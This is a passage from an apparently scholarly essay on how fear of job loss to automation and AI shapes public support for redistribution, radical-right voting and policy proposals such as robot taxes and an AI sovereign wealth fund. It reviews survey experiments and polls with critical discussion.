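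An American experiment, reported in Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), did change opinions. In the spring of 2022, the researchers asked 4,284 workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was about 35%. Golin and Rauh then told half of the workers the average answer that people in the same occupation had given in an earlier survey. Some heard that the figure came from expert economists, and others that it came from people like themselves. For example, a cook who had answered 10% might see a figure of 45%, which was 35 percentage points worse than their own estimate.

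People whose news was worse by 50 points or more became more supportive of redistribution, by about a third of a standard deviation on an index of taxes and benefits. They wanted the average income tax rate to be 4 percentage points higher and favoured a larger basic income. Milder bad news had about a third of that effect on the index, and good news had no consistent effect. Workers who received very bad news were also 9 percentage points more likely to expect to join a union or stay in one, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

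Golin and Rauh's result does not necessarily contradict Zhang's. Only about 55% of the people they informed received bad news, and on average the figure they saw was just 2.4 points higher than their own guess. Telling workers what their colleagues expect would therefore hardly change average opinion, even if it strongly affected the few who had been much too optimistic.

The effect of the news was also much weaker than the link between fear of job loss and support for redistribution in the same data. Among otherwise similar workers, those certain of losing their jobs scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on the redistribution index than those who saw no danger. News that was 100 points worse, the same distance on the scale, raised the score by only 0.22 standard deviations.

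### Why the surveys show more than the experiments

Part of that difference may arise because people who fear automation already differ from those who don't. Golin and Rauh give the example of workers who adapt slowly, and who might both fear new machines and want a larger welfare state for that reason. Giving people information cannot reproduce that part of the link, because it doesn't change their abilities or character. The same applies to people who chose routine work because they value security.

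Beliefs are also hard to change. Someone who reads one figure on a screen may believe only some of it, so 100 points of bad news might raise their fear by far less than 100 points. A clerk whose employer installs new software every year and doesn't replace colleagues who leave gets the message repeatedly, from a source that is harder to dismiss. Short experiments are therefore poor evidence about the effects of ten years of such experience, but better evidence against the idea that a few alarming reports could create a majority for redistribution.

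Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings about how automation is likely to affect jobs. The findings reduced people's worries, but they raised demand for policy among some people and lowered it among others, depending on what they had believed beforehand. Opposite reactions like these can cancel out in an average, so an experiment that finds no overall effect may still have changed many people's minds.

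In an earlier version of the same research, *Survey Evidence on Automation Angst*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) report that a majority saw automation as a major threat to overall employment, but fewer than a third were concerned about their own prospects. The models of insurance depend on people's own risk, so someone who expects only other people to lose their jobs may want to help them out of sympathy, but has no selfish reason to pay for better insurance.

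Distrust of government may weaken the demand further. Arntz and colleagues find that fear of automation was closely related to trust in government and general political beliefs, especially in the United States. A worker who doubts the state would pay a promised benefit, or expects it to go to somebody else, has little reason to accept higher taxes for it. This explanation is plausible, but a correlation between fear and trust does not show that distrust keeps worried workers from asking for help.

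According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Technological risk and policy preferences*, Gallego and colleagues suggest that the Spanish results may also reflect how little reason politicians had given voters to connect automation with welfare benefits. Americans who read a story about automation tended not to see it as especially unfair to workers, and thought firms were justified in automating. People who think job losses are nobody's fault may not see them as a matter for government.

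Many surveys covered only redistribution or benefits, so they could not show whether workers wanted to block or slow automation. Slower automation would let people keep their whole wage, their colleagues and their standing in the community, whereas a benefit replaces only part of a wage for a limited time. The handloom weavers had likewise asked for a minimum wage rather than relief. Gallego and colleagues note that slowing technology may cost the economy more than redistribution would, but that politicians may still promise to slow it if that becomes popular.

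## Why displaced workers often turned to the radical right

A worker who wants better unemployment benefits can't vote for them separately, because parties offer packages of policies. Someone who wants both higher benefits and less immigration may have to choose between a left party that offers the first and a right-wing party that offers the second. Fear of losing a job can therefore add votes to a party with no plans to improve unemployment insurance. Since the 1990s this has often helped the radical right, meaning nationalist, anti-immigration parties that campaign against established elites. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, calls the pattern a puzzle, because many of these parties do not support wider welfare transfers and existing transfers have not kept workers from voting for them.

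### Robots and votes

A voter's present job is a poor guide to how robots have affected them. A welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a taxi would look safe. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore predicted which occupations each person would probably have held before robots spread, using the person's characteristics and the jobs that then existed in their region. In simplified form:

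exposure = (sum over occupations of the chance of holding the job × how easily machines can do it) × pace of robot adoption in the country

Suppose a man with little education in a car-making region would have had a 40% chance of a factory job that scores 0.8 for automatability, and a 60% chance of other jobs that score 0.3. His average score, weighted by those chances, is 0.50. A woman with a degree in the same region, with only a 5% chance of the factory job, would average about 0.33. A comparison of regions would treat the two alike and miss much of the economic distress among individuals.

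The study covers 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. According to Bocconi University, where all three researchers worked, people at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th. That is a large difference, since average support in the sample was about 5%. In northern France in 2002, where exposure was especially unequal, the gap reached 6.5 points. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy. Exposure raised support for the radical left too, but by less.

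Education, sex and region predict radical-right voting for many reasons besides automation, so the design relies heavily on differences in how fast robots arrived across countries and years. The result held after Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and globalization. Still, robots are unlikely to have started the movement. Austria's Freedom Party was already winning many votes in the mid-1980s, as Bekhtiar (2025) points out, and similar parties elsewhere mostly followed a decade later.

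In the United States, Donald Trump ran on a similar message as the candidate of a mainstream party. *Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) compared the Republican share of the two-party vote in 2012 and 2016 across 3,108 counties. After controls for demography, industry, Chinese imports and differences between states, each extra robot per 1,000 workers between 2011 and 2015 was associated with a gain of 0.5 percentage points in that share. An instrument based on each area's mix of industries in 1980 raised the estimate to 1.3 points. A second instrument, based on robots in Europe, was too weak to be informative with all the controls included.

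Under the 1.3-point estimate, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan if robot exposure had grown by 10% less, and the presidency if it had grown by 95% less. Winning the presidency depends on Pennsylvania, which she would have carried by 0.01% of the vote. Under the 0.5-point estimate, only Michigan's result would have changed. Both figures depend heavily on car-making areas, as the estimates for disability claims did. The study is better evidence that robots helped Trump than that they decided the election.

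Office workers and professionals may react similarly. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated*, which uses a 2022 survey, finds that graduates who felt threatened by technology were more likely to support populist right-wing parties and less likely to support the left. Their views on social policy explained only a small part of this link.

### Losing standing without losing the job

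Many of these voters were not displaced. Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, estimates that routine workers still make up 25 to 30% of the workforce in rich democracies, and many keep their jobs even as their occupations shrink. Kurer used surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to compare routine workers whose careers later diverged, and weighted them so that those who lost their jobs and those who kept them had similar earlier histories.

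Routine workers who kept their jobs but lost relative position moved towards conservative and especially right-wing populist parties. Those who lost their jobs responded more on economic grounds. The two groups may have reacted differently because they lack different things. An unemployed bank clerk needs an income, which higher unemployment benefits partly provide. A clerk who still has a job, but whose branch has stopped hiring and whose old classmates now earn far more, gains little from them and may be more attracted by a promise to restore an older social order. Kurer suggests that traditional welfare policy may therefore be ineffective against right-wing populism.

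Other researchers measure the loss of standing differently. *Who Is Left Behind?* ranks people by income and links a fall in rank to radical-right voting. A worker can fall in rank without becoming poorer if everyone else's pay rises more. Kurer and van Staalduinen measure the gap between the status people expected as children and the status they reached.

In the United States, race affected how people understood the loss of factory jobs. Baccini and Weymouth studied three presidential elections and found that where factories had laid off many people, white voters were more likely to support Republican challengers and Black voters were more likely to vote for Democrats. They argue that some white voters saw the decline of industry as a threat to their group's position. Lost income alone would not explain why the two groups' votes shifted in opposite directions after similar lay-offs.

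Many of the people who most needed better benefits did not vote. Häusermann (2019), in *Dualization and electoral realignment*, argues that unemployment and insecure work are most common among service workers, who mostly abstain. The populist right grew mainly by winning over skilled and routine manufacturing workers, the traditional labour-market insiders. These workers often had decent protection already, which helps explain why the populist right's success created so little pressure for better unemployment insurance.

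### Blaming trade and immigrants

Foreign competitors are easier to blame than machines, and politicians can take advantage of this. Frey and colleagues note that Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016 but promised to bring back mining and factory jobs that machines had taken over long before.

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, tested how the cause of a lay-off affects what people want from government. In 2018 they showed 5,685 Americans a news story about a garment factory with 900 workers. In six versions the factory was about to close because of new technology, weak demand, bad management or one of three kinds of move abroad. A seventh version mentioned no job losses. Participants then chose one way for the federal government to respond.

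| Preferred response | No job losses | Factory closing, all causes |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 19% | 10% |
| Give workers financial help or training | 70% | 69% |
| Restrict garment imports | 9% | 20% |

News of the closure made people more supportive of import limits but did not change their support for financial help. Members of Congress from districts exposed to Chinese competition had similarly changed their votes on trade but not on benefits. Stories about a move abroad raised demand for import limits two to three times as much as stories about technology or weak demand. That demand was 6 percentage points higher when the destination was Cambodia rather than France. Even closures with nothing to do with trade made people somewhat more protectionist. Bad management was the only cause that increased support for financial help, perhaps because a tariff would also have rewarded the managers.

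Respondents could choose only one answer, so the experiment can't show whether people who already favoured financial help wanted it to be more generous. Restricting the machines wasn't among the options, though some respondents might have preferred it.

Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, compared automation with an unexplained lay-off rather than with offshoring. In this experiment, 2,977 Americans read that a food company was dismissing a fifth of its workers, and some were also told that machines would replace those workers. This added information changed support for retraining and financial help by 0.002 standard deviations, for taxing and regulating firms by 0.03, and for tariffs and immigration limits by −0.03. None of these effects is distinguishable from zero.

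However, when the article gave no cause, people who said they had once lost work to robots or foreign competition were more nationalist than others. This difference disappeared when the article named automation as the cause. Ladreit concludes that mistaken beliefs about the cause partly explain why hostility to trade and immigration rises after automation. The evidence is weak, since the group includes people who really had lost work to foreign competition, and Zhang's experiments found no such effect.

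People were also aware that machines were taking jobs. In a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work but able to work, 35% named technology as a reason and 32% named jobs going overseas. Some voters may know that machines took the jobs and still prefer tariffs to benefits because they hope tariffs will bring back work. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) point out that even politicians who want higher transfers tend to want less globalization too.

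### Left parties and unions

Workers who lost standing might have turned to the left if left parties had still been close to them. In the 1950s and 1960s, people with little education were more likely than graduates to vote for the left in most western democracies. By the 2010s the reverse was true in many of these countries, and social democrats increasingly relied on secure workers and the middle class, as Chueri and Törnberg note in *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026). Some social democrats had also cut benefits. Schröder's party had done so in Germany by 2005, and a steelworker there who feared for his job had little reason to see it as the defender of a generous safety net.

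However, surveys find few voters who moved straight from social democratic parties to the radical right. Those parties lost more voters to the greens and the centre right. Some workers may have stopped voting for several elections before they turned to the radical right, and others grew up in working-class families but never voted for the left. Counting direct switches therefore understates the working-class shift to the radical right, though nobody knows by how much.

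Weaker unions are a plausible explanation, but there is less evidence for it. Unions used to give members an account of who was responsible for lay-offs, and often encouraged them to vote for the left. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suspects that union decline is part of why the reaction was right-wing, and describes collecting data to test this. This is hard to test because a factory closure removes jobs and a union branch at the same time.

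### Whether generous benefits prevented the shift

Colantone, one of Stanig's co-authors, sees an advantage in automation compared with import competition. Firms that adopt robots tend to be successful, so governments could in principle tax them to pay for redistribution. It is less clear that the spending would win voters back.

Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, combined 20 waves of an international survey with data on countries' responses to industrial decline, including early retirement, public services and labour-market rules. Workers exposed to technological change were more likely to vote for the mainstream left and for right-wing populists. Differences in how states compensated workers had little effect on these voting patterns. Where spending and regulation did have an effect, they increased both kinds of voting among exposed workers.

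Thiemo Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) seems to contradict this. After 2010 a Conservative-led government in Britain cut many benefits for people of working age. Beatty and Fothergill estimated each district's annual loss per working-age adult, which ranged from £177 in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool. Fetzer compared these estimates with changes in the vote for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union. Depending on the election, the party's share rose by roughly 4 to 12 percentage points more in districts with average losses than in districts with little exposure to the cuts. In a survey that followed the same people over time, those who lost housing benefit because they had a spare bedroom also became more likely to support the party. Leave won the referendum with 51.9% of the vote, and Fetzer concludes that Britain might have voted to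 remain without the cuts.

Fetzer's and Gingrich's results are compatible because the two studies compare different things. Gingrich asks whether exposed workers vote differently in countries with more and less compensation. Generous countries also differ in other ways, and many have proportional elections, which make it easier for a new radical-right party to win seats. Fetzer asks what happened within one country when the government cut benefits. People may resent losing £900 a year without feeling grateful for a benefit they have always had, which is also Pierson's explanation for why cuts are so risky. High benefits might then do little to prevent radical-right voting, while a sudden cut increases it.

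Fetzer's estimate may partly reflect other pressures after 2010, because the districts that lost most from the cuts were poor and many had lost their industries decades earlier. The individual records reduce this problem but do not remove it. Leonardo Baccini and Thomas Sattler find that in western Europe, too, austerity raised populist votes in regions with many routine and manufacturing jobs but had little effect in other regions. The evidence that cutting benefits in declining places helps populists is much stronger than the evidence that raising benefits would have stopped the shift.

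### What radical-right parties did in office

Many radical-right voters want good pensions for people who have worked all their lives and less for people they consider undeserving. Political scientists call the wish to reserve benefits for natives "welfare chauvinism". Radical-right parties have usually governed in coalition or supported a minority government in parliament, so their partners also shaped the resulting policies.

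Pensioners and older workers generally did well when radical-right parties had a say in government. In 2019 a coalition of the radical-right League and the populist Five Star Movement let Italians retire at 62 if they had paid contributions for 38 years. Like the French Socialists in 1982, the League said this would free jobs for the young. About 380,000 people used the scheme in three years. The Danish People's Party, whose votes kept a centre-right government in power from 2001 to 2011, won an extra payment for the poorest pensioners. But in 2011 it agreed to shorten an early-retirement scheme it had promised to defend, in a deal that also brought stricter border controls.

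Immigrants lost entitlements. From 2002 Denmark paid a much lower rate of social assistance, called "start help", to people who had not lived in the country for seven of the previous eight years. From 2019 an Austrian coalition that included the Freedom Party reduced family benefits for workers whose children lived in cheaper EU countries. It also passed a law that gave less social assistance to people who spoke poor German. Courts struck down the language rule within months and the cut in family benefits in 2022.

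Unemployed people, including natives, also did badly. The Austrian coalition ended a programme of subsidized jobs for long-term unemployed people over 50. In 2010 the Danish People's Party supported cutting the maximum period of unemployment insurance from four years to two. In 2011 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary cut its maximum from nine months to three and expanded public works that paid less than the minimum wage. In 2023 Giorgia Meloni's government in Italy began to withdraw a minimum income from people it considered able to work. Those whose households included no children, disabled relatives or people over 60 could instead receive €350 a month in 2024, for up to a year, if they joined training or similar activities.

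The American law of July 2025 has some of the same features, although Trump's Republicans are a broader party. It tightened work requirements, gave people over 65 a temporary tax deduction, and ended most refugees' eligibility for food stamps.

Leonce Röth, Alexandre Afonso and Dennis Spies (2018) compared western European governments from 1970 to 2010. Right-wing governments that included or depended on the radical right cut redistribution less than other right-wing governments but deregulated the economy more. This fits a party whose working-class voters value their benefits and whose small-business voters dislike regulation. However, the finding rests on a small number of governments, and a measure of total redistribution can hide a shift in benefits from unemployed people to pensioners.

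The comparison also leaves out the radical right's effect on who governs. If its support puts the centre right in office instead of a left government, benefits may end up lower even though the radical right softens some of the cuts. Allan and Scruggs found that the governing party still affected benefit levels, so this could matter, but it is hard to know which government would have formed without that support.

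The radical right changed whom welfare states serve more clearly than it changed their size. It favoured pensioners and people with long work records, but there is no good evidence that it caused a general shrinking of welfare states. This shift does little for a machine operator who loses a job at 40 and runs out of unemployment insurance before finding another, though it offers something to one who loses a job at 62.

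## What voters and parties have asked for so far in response to AI

Generative AI can do parts of many office and professional jobs, so people with degrees now have some of the worries that machine operators had earlier. In 2024 the OECD asked more than 27,000 people in 27 countries how likely an AI tool such as ChatGPT was to take over their job, or their job opportunities, within five years. Of those who chose an answer, about 35% thought it likely or very likely, and the share was similar at every level of education. It varied far more between countries, from around 20% in Austria and Estonia to over half in South Korea and Turkey.

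If the insurance models are right, worry this widespread should make better unemployment benefits popular among well-paid people too. So far, people who fear AI have been more interested in taxing it than in improving those benefits.

### Fear of AI and support for policies

The table shows how many people in the OECD survey would support each policy as a response to new technology, after adjusting for age, sex, education, income and type of job contract.

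| Policy | People who think AI is likely to take their job | People who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | about 60% | about 47% |
| Universal basic income | about 55% | about 50% |
| Better unemployment benefits | nearly half | nearly half, but slightly fewer |
| More adult training | about 53% | over 60% |

Of these policies, only a robot tax might save the job itself, and the employer would pay it, at least at first. Retraining takes more effort from workers, who may spend months preparing for an occupation that AI takes over next. People who feel their own jobs are safe can favour retraining for others without having to retrain themselves.

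As in the earlier surveys, these gaps are only associations. For example, a person who distrusts technology companies might both expect the worst from AI and want to tax it. The OECD had not asked this question about AI before, so there are no answers from before ChatGPT appeared to compare with these.

People who thought that many benefit claimants did not deserve their benefits supported robot taxes and training more than others did, and unemployment benefits and a basic income less. Richer people also supported the two cash policies less, but income made no clear difference to support for robot taxes. A robot tax could therefore attract voters who would disagree about how to spend the revenue.

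In countries with high social spending, people who feared AI were less likely to want better unemployment benefits or a basic income. The 2016 European survey showed a similar pattern for automation. The OECD asked about introducing or expanding policies, and a worker who already has good unemployment insurance can reasonably oppose expanding it while strongly defending what exists, so the pattern need not mean that generous welfare states make people less willing to help. Support for robot taxes among worried people was equally high in generous and ungenerous countries, perhaps because even good benefits don't prevent job losses. The comparison is rough, since it covers only 27 countries and most social spending goes to pensions and health care rather than to unemployed people.

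### What changes when people use AI or hear about it

In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts three reading and writing tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). They told a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and the rest not to. Afterwards, those who used it were no more afraid of losing their jobs than the rest, but they were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial and 7 to 10 points less likely to regard it as a serious threat or to want the government to limit it.

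Yet the people who used ChatGPT were also more supportive of government training programmes and placed themselves further to the left. They were more supportive of guaranteed jobs and a decent living standard for unemployed people too, though these differences were barely statistically significant. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to do well themselves but worried about others, in which case their support would reflect sympathy rather than a wish to insure themselves.

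The explanation is plausible but untested. The increase in support for training came entirely from men, who were overrepresented in the sample. Support for helping unemployed people rose among men and fell by about the same amount among women. The experiment used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and people who have watched a newer system finish a whole day's work might be less relaxed about their own jobs.

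*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed support for an automation tax and for AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. The OECD survey showed a similar division.

To find out why AI had not become a divisive political issue, Battiston and his co-authors surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Among those who read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign a petition on the subject. At the end of the survey, they gave willing respondents a link to a real petition, but only about 3% of the whole sample signed it.

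The other respondents first read a statement by a fictitious politician. A pessimistic statement, which promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic statement and a balanced one also reduced willingness to sign any petition by about 3 points, while the pessimistic one had no detectable effect on it. When the researchers questioned 2,991 respondents again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

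The statements also tended to move people away from their earlier opinions, with optimists reacting most to the pessimistic message and pessimists to the optimistic one. Of those who signed a petition, 52% chose one that combined support for AI with protection for workers. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have little to gain from a strong position on AI. However, their fictitious politician had no party. When a well-known politician makes a proposal, voters also learn which side it comes from, and that could divide them even if the content does not.

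### A full income in place of a job

A government could in principle replace a displaced worker's entire wage. Jacobs asks whether that would be enough, and uses a simple model of what a worker would need in order to leave voluntarily:

income required = wage + (non-monetary value of the job − non-monetary value of life without it) ÷ value of an extra pound of income

Suppose a nurse earns £35,000 a year and, even after counting the benefit of more free time, would need another £7,000 a year to make up for losing colleagues and a sense of purpose. The nurse would leave only for £42,000 a year, or 120% of the old wage. A colleague on the same wage who would rather be at home than on the ward would leave for less than £35,000.

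In June and July 2026 Jacobs surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, of whom 7,106 had jobs. Jacobs asked the workers whether they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their current pay and rising in steps of 10 percentage points. Slightly more than half said they would leave for 80%, and about three-quarters for 100%. One in five refused even 120%. Refusal was about as common among low earners (21%) as among high earners (22%). It was most common in India, at 29%, but the online sample there was mostly educated city dwellers.

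By these answers, most workers would accept money alone, and less of it than they now earn. But leaving by choice with a secure income is different from hearing that software has made you unnecessary, so the survey probably understates what people lose in a lay-off. The offer was also hypothetical and far more generous than any basic income a government is likely to pay. (Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.)

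Workers who cared most about status accepted the lowest offers of guaranteed income. They seem to have regarded the income as a chance to find something better, since 55% of them said they would look for another job, start a business or do similar work. This may explain why they accepted so little, even if losing status helps drive people to the radical right. Finding something better would be harder if AI had taken the other jobs as well.

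Although most workers would accept a full income for themselves, few American voters want cash support to be the government's priority. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people in which 54% wanted the government to prioritize creating well-paid jobs for people displaced by AI. Only 17% chose direct income support, and 15% wanted no intervention. Among people who voted for the Democrat Kamala Harris in 2024, 21% chose income support. The firm tests political messages for Democrats, which makes the low figure for cash more convincing.

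The two surveys are compatible. Jacobs offered people their own wage or something close to it, while the income support in the American question would cover only basic needs. People may also be happy to receive support that they would hesitate to fund for others.

Answers to open-ended questions seem similar. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) reports what nearly 1,000 voters wrote when asked how people should earn a living and find purpose if AI did more of the work. They most often mentioned care, teaching and other work that depends on human contact, and many recommended skilled trades. Democrats brought up a basic income about seven times as often as Republicans. But the question was about what people should do, so respondents had little reason to mention benefits.

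Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, though it had risen more than any other issue over a year. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), more Americans reported some or a great deal of anxiety about AI's effect on privacy (66%) than on employment (49%).

### What parties say in parliament

Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 and found only 5,317 that connected AI with work. A language model sorted these by whether the speaker saw a threat or an opportunity and by what the speaker proposed. Its labels mostly matched those of human coders on a sample. Speeches on the subject are still rare but quickly becoming more common, reaching about six in every thousand in early 2026.

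Of the proposed responses, 55.2% involved investment and help with adopting AI, 21.8% regulation and restriction, 20.6% training, and only 2.3% (125 mentions) compensation. Nearly two-thirds of the compensation mentions concerned income support, and the rest concerned shorter working hours. For example, a member of Canada's New Democratic Party argued that AI could replace workers and called for better employment insurance.

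Compensation was a broad category that included redistribution and a basic income, but robot taxes counted as regulation. Over a third of the proposed regulation concerned copyright and creative work, while 27% concerned safeguards against job displacement, or roughly 6% of all proposed responses.

Party families differed less in how often they discussed AI and work than in what they said about it.

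| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat, in about nine speeches out of ten | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often threat than opportunity | Regulation and investment about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Investment and adoption |
| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives | Opportunity, in over 80% of speeches | Investment and adoption |
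| Radical right | Mostly opportunity, with slightly more mention of threats | Investment and adoption |

Governing parties were somewhat more favourable to AI than opposition parties, even within the same party family. Ministers are held responsible for economic growth, and many also want to use AI in their own departments.

Workers exposed to robots were more likely to vote for the radical right, so its enthusiasm for AI is surprising. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that national strength and the danger of falling behind fit these parties' usual message better than workplace regulation does. Their voters may also feel less threatened by AI than by robots. In Jacobs's survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI would at least somewhat likely replace them within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. If the radical right favors AI because its voters feel less threatened,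 it could change its position once AI reaches more manual jobs.

Parties that rarely propose compensation in response to AI may still want to keep unemployment benefits. Existing insurance already covers many people who lose jobs to AI, and a politician can argue for raising it without mentioning AI. The speeches come mainly from lower houses, so they leave out the American Senate, and they end before several proposals of mid-2026. Still, nearly half of the people in the OECD survey supported better unemployment benefits as a response to new technology. The survey and the speeches cover different countries and dates, but that is unlikely to explain why politicians so rarely proposed better benefits.

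### Proposals to share the profits of AI

The most ambitious American proposal would redistribute ownership of AI companies. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would create a state-owned investment fund. The bill would give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies, according to his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Thomson Reuters reports that the companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares rather than money. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* explains that a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would control the public's shareholder votes.

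The fund would initially pay out 5% of its value a year. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each person in the country, which is the figure McNeal (2026) reports in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*. The fund would also provide money for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

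This dividend would give $1,000 to a translator who lost a $60,000 job to AI, less than 2% of the old wage, and the same amount to a neighbour who was still working. The payment is about 1% of American GDP per head, so it is a very small basic income and hardly a replacement for unemployment insurance. Even this sum is uncertain, because share prices might fall if investors feared another such tax. Most large technology companies also pay their shareholders much less than 5% a year, so the fund might have to sell shares to keep up the payments.

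President Trump and OpenAI have favoured a voluntary version, in which AI companies would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Fortune (2026) reports industry estimates of a stake between 1% and 5%. At the share prices and payout rate in Sanders's plan, that would pay each person $20 to $100 a year. Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies and prefers this kind of "pre-distribution" to handing out cash. Both sides agree that the public should own part of the industry, but they disagree about whether companies may refuse and how large the stake should be.

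### How to read the 69% in favour

The polling company Verasight surveyed Americans about Sanders's proposal in the two days after he introduced the bill. Among the 849 respondents who read that "a Senator" had made the proposal, 69% supported making AI companies hand over half of their shares to "a fund owned by the American public", 21% strongly and 48% somewhat. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) wrongly attributes the 69% to all 1,690 respondents.

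Respondents had to either support or oppose the fund, though most had probably never heard of the proposal. On a question in the same survey about who should have the final say on AI safety, they could answer that they were not sure, and 35% did. Purely as an illustration, if 35% had also been unsure about the fund, and the rest had split in the same proportions as the full sample, support would have been about 45%.

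The question also left out the costs. Half of the companies' shares would come from existing owners, including people with pension savings, and critics expect investors to put less money into American AI. Schena (2026) points out that such a fund would require many hard choices, none of which respondents had to make. The question also didn't mention the $1,000 dividend, which might have increased support.

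Support was lower in a Verasight poll earlier in June, which let people tick every policy on a list that they wanted politicians to adopt. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that a tax on AI with a dividend for the public came first, but only 39.9% ticked it. The two polls asked different people about different policies, so the gap does not measure the effect of wording alone. People also tend to tick fewer items on a list than they would approve one at a time. It seems safe to conclude that the idea is popular compared with other AI policies, but not that seven in ten voters would still want it after a campaign against it.

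Question wording can even produce contradictory answers. In Blue Rose Research's March 2026 survey, 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year. The figure rose to 56% when the question specified job loss because of AI, although the broader question already included such losses.

The other half of Verasight's respondents learned that the senator was Sanders, and 64% of them supported the proposal. With about 840 people in each group, the five-point difference could be due to chance. The drop among Republicans was larger, from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), though that comparison includes fewer people. If the larger drop is real, AI may have stayed out of party conflict partly because few well-known politicians were closely associated with it.

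### From proposals to law

The Next Web judged in 2026 that Sanders's bill would not pass in the present Congress, which ends in early January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed stopping the construction of new AI data centres, which would slow the technology but not compensate anyone. Democratic Senator Ed Markey has included "sharing the AI wealth" among six priorities for AI policy.

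Courts in China have ruled that replacing a worker with AI is not a lawful reason for dismissal. Like a robot tax, these rulings protect jobs rather than the incomes of people who have lost them. They don't help young people whom companies never hire because AI does the work.

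## What the record predicts if AI displaces many workers

So far, AI seems to have reduced employment mainly by slowing hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth between 2005 and 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that employers had never hired the missing workers. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers accept that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

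If many more people lose work to AI, past waves suggest that the welfare response will depend on how many voters share the risk, how fast jobs disappear, and whether the people affected can claim existing benefits. It will also depend on whether governments can tax the gains and whether anyone powerful still needs the displaced workers.

### Who is at risk

Young graduates are the group to monitor for displacement by AI. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in unemployment among all graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, even after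 including people who wanted a job but weren't searching.

Both findings could be right. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed, and an average across all degrees can hide a fall in employment for a few of them. But Fairlie and Wu's result is evidence against any claim that AI had already caused mass graduate unemployment by August 2026.

Older graduates still look fairly safe. They made up a quarter of unemployed Americans in September 2025, a record, but only 2.8% of them were out of work, according to Bloomberg's *One in Four Unemployed Americans Has a College Degree, Most Ever* (2025). *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultants Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that 11 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, and that more than 70% of the declining employment is in the two lowest-paid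 fifths of jobs, such as office support and retail. The estimate covers other kinds of automation and economic change as well as AI.

This matters because well-paid voters have a selfish reason to fund insurance only if they are at risk too, as in the earlier example with three income groups. Management, professional, sales and office jobs, which are the most exposed to AI, employ more than half of American workers, close to the share that farming and industry employed across rich countries in 1960, before social spending grew rapidly. AI could therefore frighten as large a share of voters as deindustrialization did. It hasn't yet, because most people who already have these jobs have kept them.

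### People without a work record

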